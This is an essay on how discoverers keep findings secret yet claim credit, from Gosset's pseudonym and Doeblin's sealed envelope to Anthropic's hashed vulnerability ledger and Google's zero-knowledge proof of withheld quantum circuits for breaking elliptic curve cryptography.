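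Coppersmith's 1994 paper established IBM's priority but did little to change who got the credit. He adopted Biham and Shamir's terminology and mentioned IBM's name for the attack only in passing. In his 1996 magazine article *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis*, Schneier introduced the method as one of two powerful attacks that had "recently" been invented.

Coppersmith was describing his own team's work 20 years later in IBM's own journal, so he was not a neutral source. But the government had published the tables in 1977, and anyone could check how well they resisted the attack. GCHQ had no comparable public evidence in 1997. Coppersmith also admitted that, as far as he remembered, the team had not used a stricter rule that would have helped against linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack by Mitsuru Matsui. This makes his account more believable, since the tables were strongest against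 the attack the team said it knew.

The tables don't show which member of the team discovered the attack, and Coppersmith did not say. IBM eventually got some recognition as an institution, but the discoverer, if there was only one, remains anonymous. Coppersmith had not finished his master's degree in 1974. By 1994 he was a researcher at IBM and a fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, so keeping the secret does not seem to have hurt his career.

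### Why Gosset signed himself "Student"

Guinness let William Gosset publish his statistical method, but not under his own name. Gosset joined the Dublin brewery in 1899 with a degree in chemistry. Brewers often had only a handful of measurements, while the statistical theory of the time was designed for large samples. Gosset wrote an internal report on the subject in 1904 and later spent two terms in the statistician Karl Pearson's London laboratory. Pearson's journal, *Biometrika*, printed Gosset's solution in March 1908 as *The Probable Error of a Mean*, with the byline "By Student".

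Suppose one variety of barley yields more than another on four plots, by 1, 2, 3 and 6 units. The average difference is 3, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the four figures, is about 2.16. To test whether the difference could be luck, the standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of measurements, and the average is divided by the result. In modern notation this gives t: 3 ÷ (2.16 ÷ √4), or about 2.78. If the two varieties were equally good, large-sample theory would put the chance of a value this high at about 0.3 per cent. But four measurements give a poor estimate of the true spread, and an estimate that is too low makes the result look too impressive. Gosset's method allows for this and puts the chance at about 3.5 per cent, more than ten times as high.

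Writers disagree about why Guinness insisted on a pseudonym, and Zabell (2008) compares their explanations in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*. The American statistician Harold Hotelling wrote in 1930 that the company had forbidden its chemists to publish. Gosset pleaded that his mathematics would be of no practical use to other brewers, and Guinness let him publish, but only under a pseudonym, "to avoid difficulties with the rest of the staff". Egon Pearson, Karl's son, thought Guinness probably wanted to keep rivals from finding out that it was training its scientists in statistics. Zabell finds this plausible, at least for the pseudonyms that other Guinness employees used later. By the 1920s the brewery had a large statistical group, when few scientists in industry used such methods.

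The two explanations are compatible, but Pearson's better explains what the pseudonym could protect. Readers of *Biometrika* could use the formula, but would not have known that a successful brewery thought it worth paying for. Gosset also illustrated the formula with other people's data, including an experiment on whether drugs helped ten patients to sleep. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *William Sealy Gossett, a.k.a. Student* (2012), a column by an admirer, concluded that he left out his own figures to protect the company's trade secrets.

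### How statisticians came to know Gosset

Gosset published 21 papers over 25 years, all but one of them as Student. Because he kept the same pseudonym, readers could connect the papers and respect their author without knowing who he was. The people best placed to help him knew his identity. Karl Pearson had taught him, and in 1912 the young statistician Ronald Fisher sent him a rigorous proof of the 1908 result. Fisher later extended the method to other problems and included it in his widely used 1925 textbook.

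By 1930 Gosset was so well known in Britain that Hotelling thought naming him in print would not betray a confidence. Americans had been guessing that Student was Egon Pearson or the Prince of Wales. According to Eat This Podcast, the secret came out officially only after Gosset's death in 1937. In an obituary, Fisher called him "one of the most original minds in contemporary science".

Few statisticians had taken much notice of the paper at first. Gosset told Fisher in 1934 that "in the pre Fisher days no one paid the slightest attention" to it. The pseudonym probably didn't cause this neglect, and Fisher's support seems to have mattered more. Jakob Lüroth in 1876 and Francis Edgeworth in 1883 had derived the same distribution by another route and published it under their own names, but statisticians call it Student's.

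Two other Guinness employees gained much less from the same arrangement. Edward Somerfield, who had worked with Fisher, published as "Mathetes", and George Story, who had worked with Pearson, as "Sophister". Eat This Podcast describes both as essentially unknown. Their papers may have been less important, but a pseudonym is also less useful to someone who publishes little, because it is less likely to become well known.

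Gosset also did well inside the company, rising to head brewer. The Guinness archives hold more than 350 of his reports, on subjects from hops and casks to advertising, and historians have only recently begun to publish work based on them.

### When someone else patents a secret process

A company that keeps a process secret may find that someone else patents it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered this in *W.L. Gore & Associates, Inc. v. Garlock, Inc.* (1983). In October 1969 Robert Gore discovered that he could stretch rods of PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon, to more than ten times their length if he pulled them as fast as possible. Experts had believed that only slow stretching would keep the rods from breaking. His company applied for a patent in May 1970 and made the stretched material into breathable rainwear and artificial arteries.

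When Gore's company sued a competitor, Garlock, for infringement, Garlock argued that the process was not new. John Cropper, a New Zealander, had built a machine in 1966 for making stretched PTFE tape. In 1968 he sold it to the Budd Company, which promised to keep the details secret and had its employees sign confidentiality agreements. A lower court held that Budd's use of the machine made Gore's process patent invalid.

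The appeal court disagreed. Budd had sold tape, but nobody could learn how it was made by examining it. Budd and Cropper might have lost their own right to a patent by selling the tape for more than a year before applying, but this did not affect Gore's right. Chief Judge Markey called early public disclosure "a linchpin of the patent system". He wrote that the law favours a later inventor who promptly applies for a patent over an earlier one who profits from a process while hiding it.

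The judges assumed for the sake of argument that Budd had used the patented process, but noted that nobody had proved Budd used the whole invention early enough to count against the patent. They did not find that Cropper had made the discovery before Gore. Gore still lost the broadest claim in the process patent, because his own company had already used that part of the process without keeping it secret.

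The ruling resembles Merton's account of science, in which discoverers gain ownership of a finding by disclosing it. But a company can decide that secrecy is worth the risk of losing a patent, and the employee who made the invention then misses out on having their name on a public document. A secret process does nothing for their reputation outside the company. American law has since moved further in favour of prompt filing, and for applications made since March 2013, priority between rival inventors generally goes to the first to file.

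### Patents under secrecy orders

The government can keep inventors' work secret even when they file promptly. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the wartime system. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to impose secrecy on any application whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office suspended the application instead of rejecting it, so the applicant kept the original filing date, much as the *Physical Review* preserved the dates of the withheld fission papers. Applicants could offer the invention to the government and seek payment for its use if they eventually received a patent. Anyone who disclosed the invention without permission risked losing the patent and, from 1941, two years in prison.

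Wartime applicants could not appeal secrecy orders. A recommendation from any one of four government agencies was enough to impose an order, but the patent office would lift it early only if all four agreed. One American order barred National Cash Register from pursuing a patent application in Britain, though the company stood to lose its British patent rights if it didn't.

The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. Two applications for cryptographic inventions stayed secret until 2000. They kept their filing dates, but after more than half a century these were probably little use to the inventors. Since 1951 orders have lasted a year at a time, though the government can renew them. Applicants can appeal and can still claim compensation.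 Orders are now much rarer, with 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015.

### What happened to the secret inventions

Gross found records of 8,475 wartime applications under secrecy orders, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so he could not simply compare these patents with others. Instead, he used the mass cancellation of the orders in 1945, when an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he compared the once-secret patents with others filed that year in the same technical field, and looked at whether the gap in later citations changed as the period of secrecy became shorter.

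Across all the patents, the length of secrecy made no clear difference to whether later patents cited them. It did matter for inventors not under contract to the government's wartime research agency. Their secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the invention and faded in later ones. Gross concluded that secrecy had deprived these inventions of a generation of follow-on work but had not caused people to forget them permanently.

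Government contractors showed no such effect, possibly because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. If so, their work benefited from a restricted audience, as the fission papers did when Breit's committee circulated them.

Patent examiners made most of these citations to identify similar earlier inventions, so they are better evidence of later work on the same subject than of the respect from other inventors that Merton had in mind. They also went unrecorded until 1947, so they miss the earliest follow-on work. Gross therefore also traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents, and found a similar pattern. From 1945, words from secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books, which suggests that the secrecy orders had kept the inventions out of public view.

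Secrecy also delayed sales. Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10 per cent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in each edition, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions. By the 1949 edition, the two groups did not differ significantly.

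Companies with a high share of their patent applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Gross could not be certain whether the companies had stopped inventing or only stopped filing, though he thought the small ones had probably cut back on research. Any that kept inventing in secret were in Budd's position, because a competitor could later patent the same process.

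## Anthropic's dated hashes for undisclosed software flaws

Discoverers can keep a result secret while preparing to prove later that they had it. In 1610 Galileo saw what looked like two smaller bodies beside Saturn, which were really its rings. To establish his claim before announcing the discovery, he sent 37 scrambled letters to Prague, where the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to decode them. Later that year Galileo gave the answer, a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be threefold". In 1676 the English experimenter Robert Hooke published 14 letters in alphabetical order. Two years later he rearranged them into *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs.

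Kepler rearranged all 37 letters of Galileo's anagram into a different Latin sentence, which hailed two moons of Mars. The string could have supported either claim, because an anagram dates a set of letters but does not tie its author to one meaning.

### Doeblin's sealed envelope

The French Academy of Sciences offered a more secure option by registering and storing sealed envelopes. *On the exchanges between W. Doeblin and B. Hostinský* (2024) explains that the Academy keeps an envelope closed until the author or their heirs ask for it, or a hundred years have passed. During the German occupation, scientists who could not publish for racial or political reasons used these envelopes.

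Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician whose family had fled Berlin in 1933, was a soldier in the French army when he sent the Academy a manuscript called "On Kolmogorov's equation" in February 1940. He apparently meant to finish it after the war. On 21 June, as his unit fell apart, he killed himself in a barn in the Vosges.

The envelope stayed shut for 60 years. Kahane, in *The Doeblin affair*, credits Bernard Bru with discovering that it existed and then trying to get it opened. The Academy opened it in May 2000, with the consent of Doeblin's brother.

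It contained a formula for quantities that change at random. Suppose a quantity stands at 10 and is equally likely to move to 9 or 11. Its average stays at 10, but its square becomes 81 or 121, which average 101 instead of 100. Ordinary calculus ignores this extra amount. The Japanese mathematician Kiyoshi Itô developed a formula that includes it when the quantity changes continuously, and that formula became the basis of his stochastic calculus. *Wolfgang Doeblin* (2008) describes Doeblin's and Itô's formulas as comparable. Zverkina (2016) goes further, writing that Doeblin had proved Itô's formula, which Itô first published in 1942.

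Doeblin was therefore about two years ahead, and the Academy, which had no stake in the matter, could confirm the date. Some mathematicians, including Vassiliou, now use the name Itô–Doeblin formula, but Itô's readers had already been building on his version for almost six decades. The envelope was proof of Doeblin's priority, but he could not be recognized for the work while hardly anyone knew the envelope existed.

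### How a hash commitment works

A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose as the envelope, but no academy has to store it. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any document into a fixed-length code called a hash. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw on line 42 of a program. A toy hash function might square a number and keep the fourth to seventh digits of the result.

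1. The researcher writes the document, which is just the number 42.
2. The researcher adds a random string, 917, to make 42917.
3. The square of 42917 is 1,841,868,889, so the researcher publishes the hash 1868 and keeps everything else secret.
4. Once someone has repaired the flaw, the researcher reveals 42 and 917. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get 1868.

If the researcher later claimed that the document had said line 43, the same calculation would give 8702. Without the random string, a rival who suspected a flaw in a 1,000-line program could find the line by hashing every line number and looking for a match.

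This toy example would be easy to cheat because it has only 10,000 possible hashes. SHA-3-512, a standard hash function, has more than 10¹⁵⁴. Someone could cheat by preparing two documents with the same hash and choosing between them later, but with SHA-3-512, finding such a pair would take roughly 10⁷⁷ attempts.

A commitment proves that an exact text existed by the time its hash became public, but the text may be wrong or trivial. The researcher could also have committed separately to all 1,000 possible line numbers and revealed only the one that turned out to be right. Readers can detect this trick only if they can see every commitment, including those the researcher never opens.

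### The ledger of flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to about 50 organisations. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they could not describe more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found, because these were still unpatched. They instead printed 15 hashes and promised to publish the document behind each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which "could be empty".

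Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Outsiders could not tell how often the model raised false alarms. More hashes would not have revealed this, because Anthropic chose which findings to hash.

On 22 May Anthropic opened a public ledger, which comes closer to showing every commitment. Each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of a file about one flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the file holds the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, steps for reproducing it, severity ratings, and the times of discovery and of the file's creation. The list does not mention a random string, but this probably matters little, since an outsider would have to guess a long technical report word for word to match the hash.

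Under coordinated disclosure, Anthropic first reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The ledger becomes more detailed as the process goes on:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a "date committed" |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
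| When the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and an identifier, normally with the hashed file |

Anthropic does not remove hashes, even for findings it withdraws. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates among them. Anyone can therefore see roughly how many commitments did not lead to a valid new finding, which was not possible with the 15 hashes in April.

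By the same date Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12 per cent. As of May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or about 6 per cent. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94 per cent as real, but 3,225 of the reported flaws had gone to maintainers without this outside review.

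Maintainers can be harder to convince than the firms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, cites Daniel Stenberg's experience with the program curl. Of five findings from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but his example shows why a commitment cannot replace expert review, because all five findings could have had equally valid hashes.

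### The "date committed"

When the ledger opened, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its hashes could be used to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By November the company had added the caveat that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

The difference is large for a flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the flaw's page on the ledger, gives 20 March as the date committed. But the hashed file gives its creation date as 14 May, so Anthropic cannot have computed that hash in March. The "date committed" matches the discovery time in the file to the minute.

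FreeBSD had announced the flaw on 26 March, so nobody needs the hash to establish when Anthropic knew about it. For a flaw that is still secret, outsiders would have only Anthropic's word for any date before the hash appeared. The reveal dates are also unreliable. Anthropic gives 2 June as the reveal date for the FreeBSD flaw, but *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that Garrity could not find it in the ledger a week later. He later attributed misleading dates to infrequent bulk updates.

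A post to a public mailing list provides some outside evidence of when the ledger's early entries appeared. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted on 23 May, Coopersmith (2026) wrote that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries. He did not copy the hashes, so his post confirms the ledger's length but cannot be used to date any particular entry.

An independent time-stamping service could fill this gap. Anthropic would send it a hash, and the service would add the time and sign both. The hash would not reveal the flaw, and the service would have no more stake in the date than the *Physical Review* had when it sent Szilard receipts for his paper. Anthropic could also date every entry at once by hashing the whole ledger at each update and having that hash stamped. A stamp cannot be backdated, however, so it would protect a finding only from the day Anthropic obtained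 the stamp.

### Who gets the credit

Credit for the FreeBSD flaw varies across four records. In its public advisory, FreeBSD (2026) credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". GCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, gives the same credit, labeled "finder". In *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026), the developer who wrote the fix, named only Carlini, as the person who reported the flaw. On its own page for the flaw, Anthropic wrote that Claude discovered it and the company's security team checked it.

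The hashed file includes Carlini's email to FreeBSD, in which he told the maintainers that he had used a language model to find the bug but had validated it himself. The file has no field for the finder, so his name appears only because someone included the email. A ledger entry can therefore help Anthropic prove priority without helping the employee who did the work.

VulnCheck found 40 public records in April that credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners. Of these, 28 were for the Firefox browser, and each named the same seven employees "using Claude from Anthropic". An employer reading them could not tell who had found which flaw. Most of the others credited Calif.io, an outside security firm, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* requires staff to label reports that originated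 with AI, but has no rule about whom to credit, which in practice the software's maintainers decide.

Maintainers' records of priority are also better than the ledger's. In April OpenSSL (2026), whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced a flaw that Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout of the security company Aisle had reported on 6 January. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic had reported it independently on 10 March. OpenSSL named all three and gave both dates. Aisle noted that it was 63 days ahead and attributed the discovery to its "autonomous AI system". Both companies credited their AI on their own pages, while the maintainers credited people. The companies have a commercial reason to credit their AI, but a researcher looking for a job needs to be credited by name, as the maintainers did.

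OpenSSL's June advisory shows how common multiple discovery has become in this field. It lists four separate reports of one flaw, dated 12 March, 17 April, 27 May and 28 May, the second of which was Gaynor's (OpenSSL, 2026). Three people reported another flaw within 13 days. OpenSSL publicly credited all the reporters. This is more generous than the priority rule in science, and it is possible because the reports reach the maintainer privately before anyone publishes. OpenSSL also names whoever wrote the repair. Advisories would be even more useful as career credit if they separately identified who directed the search, which model found the flaw, and who confirmed it.

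### Findings that have no patch

Credit for finding an ordinary software flaw is coming sooner. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. One reason is that other people's models increasingly find the same bugs. Garrity had already counted 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. Once users have had time to install a patch, Anthropic can release the file with little danger, and other researchers can judge the work.

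This timetable is harder to keep when a repair is slow. Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards, and in November it admitted that some serious findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline.

A finding like that of Mara, the hypothetical researcher who learned to remove a model's safety training, may never be safe to release. She could publish a hash of her memo on the day she wrote it, then reveal the memo to prove that she had been first if a university group published the same method. But she would need the exact file and her employer's permission to show it. If nobody else found the method, a hiring committee would see only the hash, which would not show whether she had discovered anything.

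She could instead show the memo to one trusted examiner, who would check it against the hash and vouch for its importance. The committee would then rely on the examiner's judgement, and the hash would establish only the date. A zero-knowledge proof, which Google used for its withheld quantum circuits, can prove a claim about the hidden work itself.

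## Google's withheld quantum circuits

A published hash can show when a hidden document existed, but not whether the document has any value. In March 2026 a team led by Google Quantum AI, the company's quantum computing division, announced a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet's traffic, and the team kept its design for the attack secret. It avoided the problem with hashes by publishing the resources the attack would need, along with a mathematical proof that it had a design that needed no more than that.

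### What the attack would cost

In elliptic curve cryptography, the private key is a secret number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the number from the point, but an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 could do it on a large enough quantum computer. Anyone who recovered the private key to a Bitcoin address could spend the coins held there, and no bank could reverse the payment.

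No such computer exists yet, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be from the circuit, or full sequence of operations, that it would run. The machine's size depends mostly on the number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each built from hundreds of physical qubits. Its running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation.

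Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, gave figures for two circuits. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Another earlier design needed only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates.

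The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit, nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates. Half of the calculation doesn't depend on the victim's key, so a computer could do that half in advance and finish the rest about nine minutes after seeing the key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to take coins while their owner was spending them. Google's best processor has 105 qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

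### Why the team withheld the circuits

The same group had published full details of its earlier work on breaking RSA. Babbush and colleagues now argued that detailed attack plans had become too risky to release. They cited the practice of coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a flaw often wait longer to publish it if it is hard to fix. A blockchain's cryptography is very hard to replace, partly because its users have to agree on the change.

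They also thought that saying nothing would be dangerous, because cryptocurrency developers who overestimated how hard an attack would be might upgrade too late. But a cryptocurrency's value depends on trust, so an alarming figure without evidence could also do damage. The team therefore wanted to publish a figure that anyone could check. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the announcement of 31 March, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to do the same. They mentioned that they had "engaged with the U.S. government", but not what the government had said.

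Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the paper, described the decision in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, a blog post of 1 June 2026. He wrote that he had found the improvement about a year earlier and had meant to publish it, as he had with similar work. He met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing", though he didn't say from whom, and the proof was a compromise. A commenter on another researcher's blog wondered whether Google was protecting its intellectual property. Gidney's account supports the official reason, since the argument he describes was about whether attackers or defenders would gain more. But he works for Google, and outsiders have no independent record of the discussion.

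### How the proof worked

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To explain the type Google used, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

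In Google's case the secret input was the circuit, and the program was a tester whose code anyone could read. The tester did four things:

1. It computed a hash of the circuit and made the hash public.
2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the answer.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and confirmed that they were within the announced limits.

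While the tester ran, other software recorded the state of the simulated processor at every step. The proof shows that each state follows correctly from the one before. A reader who checks the proof therefore knows that the tester ran on some circuit and that the circuit passed.

This circuit performs only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve, but that step accounts for nearly all of the computation. The faster version uses at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. The whole attack needs 28 of these additions, each with three table lookups that use 65,536 gates apiece. The total is (2,100,000 + 3 × 65,536) × 28, or about 64 million gates, which is within the announced 70 million. The proof does not cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about future hardware.

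Because the test inputs came from the circuit itself, the team could not choose easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on 1 per cent of inputs would pass every test with probability 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 10³⁹. Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions go wrong, so the team did not need to prove that the circuit was correct on every input.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, wrote that he had never seen a new mathematical result announced this way. A reader of his post, *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, objected that the published hash might belong to anything. Gidney replied that the proof tied the hash to the circuit that had passed the tests. Anthropic's dated hashes for undisclosed software flaws offer no such assurance. Google's claim also has an independent date, because the public archive hosting the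 paper by Babbush and colleagues recorded its arrival on 30 March. Outsiders have only Gidney's word for the months before that.

### The forged proof

On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of what looked like a far better circuit. It had 1,164 qubits, no Toffoli gates and 8.3 million operations in total, compared with Google's 17 million. Google's original checking code accepted it.

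Keegan Ryan found and exploited mistakes in the tester. If he gave an operation an invalid code number, the tester would carry it out without counting it, so his circuit appeared to use no Toffoli gates when it used about 6 million. The tester also let a single qubit serve as both the input and the output of an operation. This allowed him to erase information in a way that a quantum circuit cannot, so his circuit could never have run on a quantum computer. Any expert would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but Ryan could have forged any total, including a believable one.

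Google fixed the bugs, and a corrected version of the paper reached the archive on 15 April, two days before Trail of Bits published. The bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. For the first two weeks, though, the proof could not rule out that Google was bluffing, and people who believed the claims were also relying on the team's reputation. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs do not remove the need for trust. Readers who no longer have to trust scientific experts must trust compilers, programming languages and proof software instead. Trail of Bits also said it had found the bugs only because Google had published a well-documented tester.

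### Schrottenloher's open circuits

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, published comparable circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). He reported that they needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and up to a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. He described the design in full and released his code. He wrote that he wanted the result to be reproducible, as earlier work had been, and that a full discussion of Google's reasons for secrecy was beyond the scope of the paper.

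This was 63 days after the archive had received Google's paper. The gap between discovery and rediscovery was longer, about a year, because Gidney had been withholding the idea since the middle of 2025. The rediscovery was not entirely independent, because Schrottenloher knew from Google's paper what resource requirements were achievable and which general approach the team had taken. He took his main idea from an earlier paper by members of the same team, about a different quantum algorithm, which had appeared some four months before the announcement. Gidney admitted the team had foreseen that anyone could work out the hidden circuits by reading its old papers and putting "two and two together". He had not expected the secret to last the year.

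Gidney's post appeared on the same day as Schrottenloher's paper. He congratulated Schrottenloher on "being the first to match our circuits" and confirmed that the key ideas were the same. This confirmation was useful because Google had published only upper limits, and nobody outside the team could otherwise know how far below them the hidden circuits were, or whether Schrottenloher had used the same method. James Ellis was not free to give Diffie such a direct answer when Diffie went to Cheltenham in 1982.

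### The ECDSA.Fail contest

Two days earlier, on 30 May, the company Eigen Labs had opened a public contest to design the most efficient circuit for the same addition step. Gidney called the contest a direct consequence of Google's paper. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report that a program checked each entry and that accepted circuits became public so that anyone could improve on them. Participants generally chose the direction of the search and left AI agents to propose, write and test changes. In about eight weeks, more than 100 people produced over 400 accepted improvements.

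The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates. The best score fell from 10.75 billion at the start to 1.496 billion by 26 July, just under half the 2.993 billion implied by Google's limits for its faster circuit.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million | at most 3.17 billion |
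| Google, fewer gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million | at most 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion |
| Contest's best on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| The same circuit, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |

Long and colleagues warned that these circuits are not strictly comparable. The contest task was easier because one of the two points was supplied as ordinary, known data. In an efficient attack, the quantum computer has to pick that point from a table as it runs. When they adapted the winning circuit to do this, it needed about 30 per cent more gates, and its score was about a third below Google's.

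The winning circuit also failed on 0.192 per cent of 100,000 fresh inputs, though it had passed all 9,024 of the contest's tests. Contestants could change the test inputs by adding operations that did nothing, and repeat this until a circuit passed. At that error rate, about one attempt in 34 million would succeed. The contest had borrowed this testing method from Google, so Google's proof likewise rules out an error rate of 1 per cent but not one of 0.2 per cent.

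A later circuit allows a fairer comparison. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, September 2026) described a repaired version with 1,419 qubits and 1.356 million gates that made no errors on another 100,000 inputs. Both the qubit and gate counts are below Google's limits for its faster circuit, though Long and colleagues still declined to claim that their circuit was strictly better.

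The contestants did not find the central idea themselves and began using it only after Schrottenloher's paper came out. The contest was then a few days old, so this is weak evidence of what the AI agents could have done with more time. The open paper was useful to the contestants, who could start refining the method as soon as they could read it.

Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote Google's paper and both papers from the contest. According to realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, he predicted after the announcement that "state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored" from then on. By September he had co-written open descriptions of circuits that appeared to need fewer resources than the ones Google had withheld.

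### How later papers divide the credit

Later research still cites Google's result. In *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) list both of Google's circuits and both of Schrottenloher's in their main table of resource requirements. They treat Google's 1,175 qubits as one of the records their 835-qubit design beats. They note that Google has not disclosed its circuits in detail, and describe Schrottenloher's as "explicit and reproducible".

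Another of their tables compares how quickly the number of qubits each method needs grows with the size of the key. It includes Schrottenloher's method but not Google's, although Babbush and colleagues had given an approximate growth rate. Google's was probably left out because other researchers cannot analyse a withheld method.

The contest papers cite Google for its resource limits and its testing method. They credit the underlying idea to the team's earlier, open paper, whose authors included Gidney and his colleague Tanuj Khattar, and they credit Schrottenloher with applying it to elliptic curves. Gidney had taken this step about a year before Schrottenloher published it, but he has little reason to object to the citation, because nobody could have learned the step from him. He and his colleagues received credit for the resource limits of their withheld work, but not for the methods they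 kept secret.

Numbers also go out of date faster than methods, because researchers stop citing a record once someone breaks it but may cite a useful method for as long as they build on it. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) was measuring its progress against a newer estimate by Häner and colleagues, of 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million gates for a whole attack. The paper took its circuit for adding points from the contest.

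Some readers gave the hidden result less credit from the start. Marin Ivezic, a consultant who advises companies on quantum threats, wrote in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that Schrottenloher had turned an "unverifiable" claim into a confirmed one. The word "unverifiable" is unfair, since anyone could verify the corrected proof. But people planning a company's defences may well prefer a circuit they can inspect to a proof they would need a cryptographer to explain.

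Even so, Google's team got much more credit than GCHQ's inventors. In his abstract, Schrottenloher describes Google's result before his own and presents his circuits as matching it. Google's announcement had made it almost impossible to write about the subject without citing the team. The discoverer was harder to identify, since the paper has nine authors and the proof names nobody. Gidney told the story himself on his blog, which a stricter confidentiality agreement would have prevented.

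### Gidney's case for publishing openly

Nobody in 2026 had a machine that could run the circuits Google withheld, so hiding them prevented no immediate thefts. Secrecy would have helped only if it had lasted until such a machine existed or until most users had upgraded. It lasted two months, and Google's target for upgrading its own systems is 2029.

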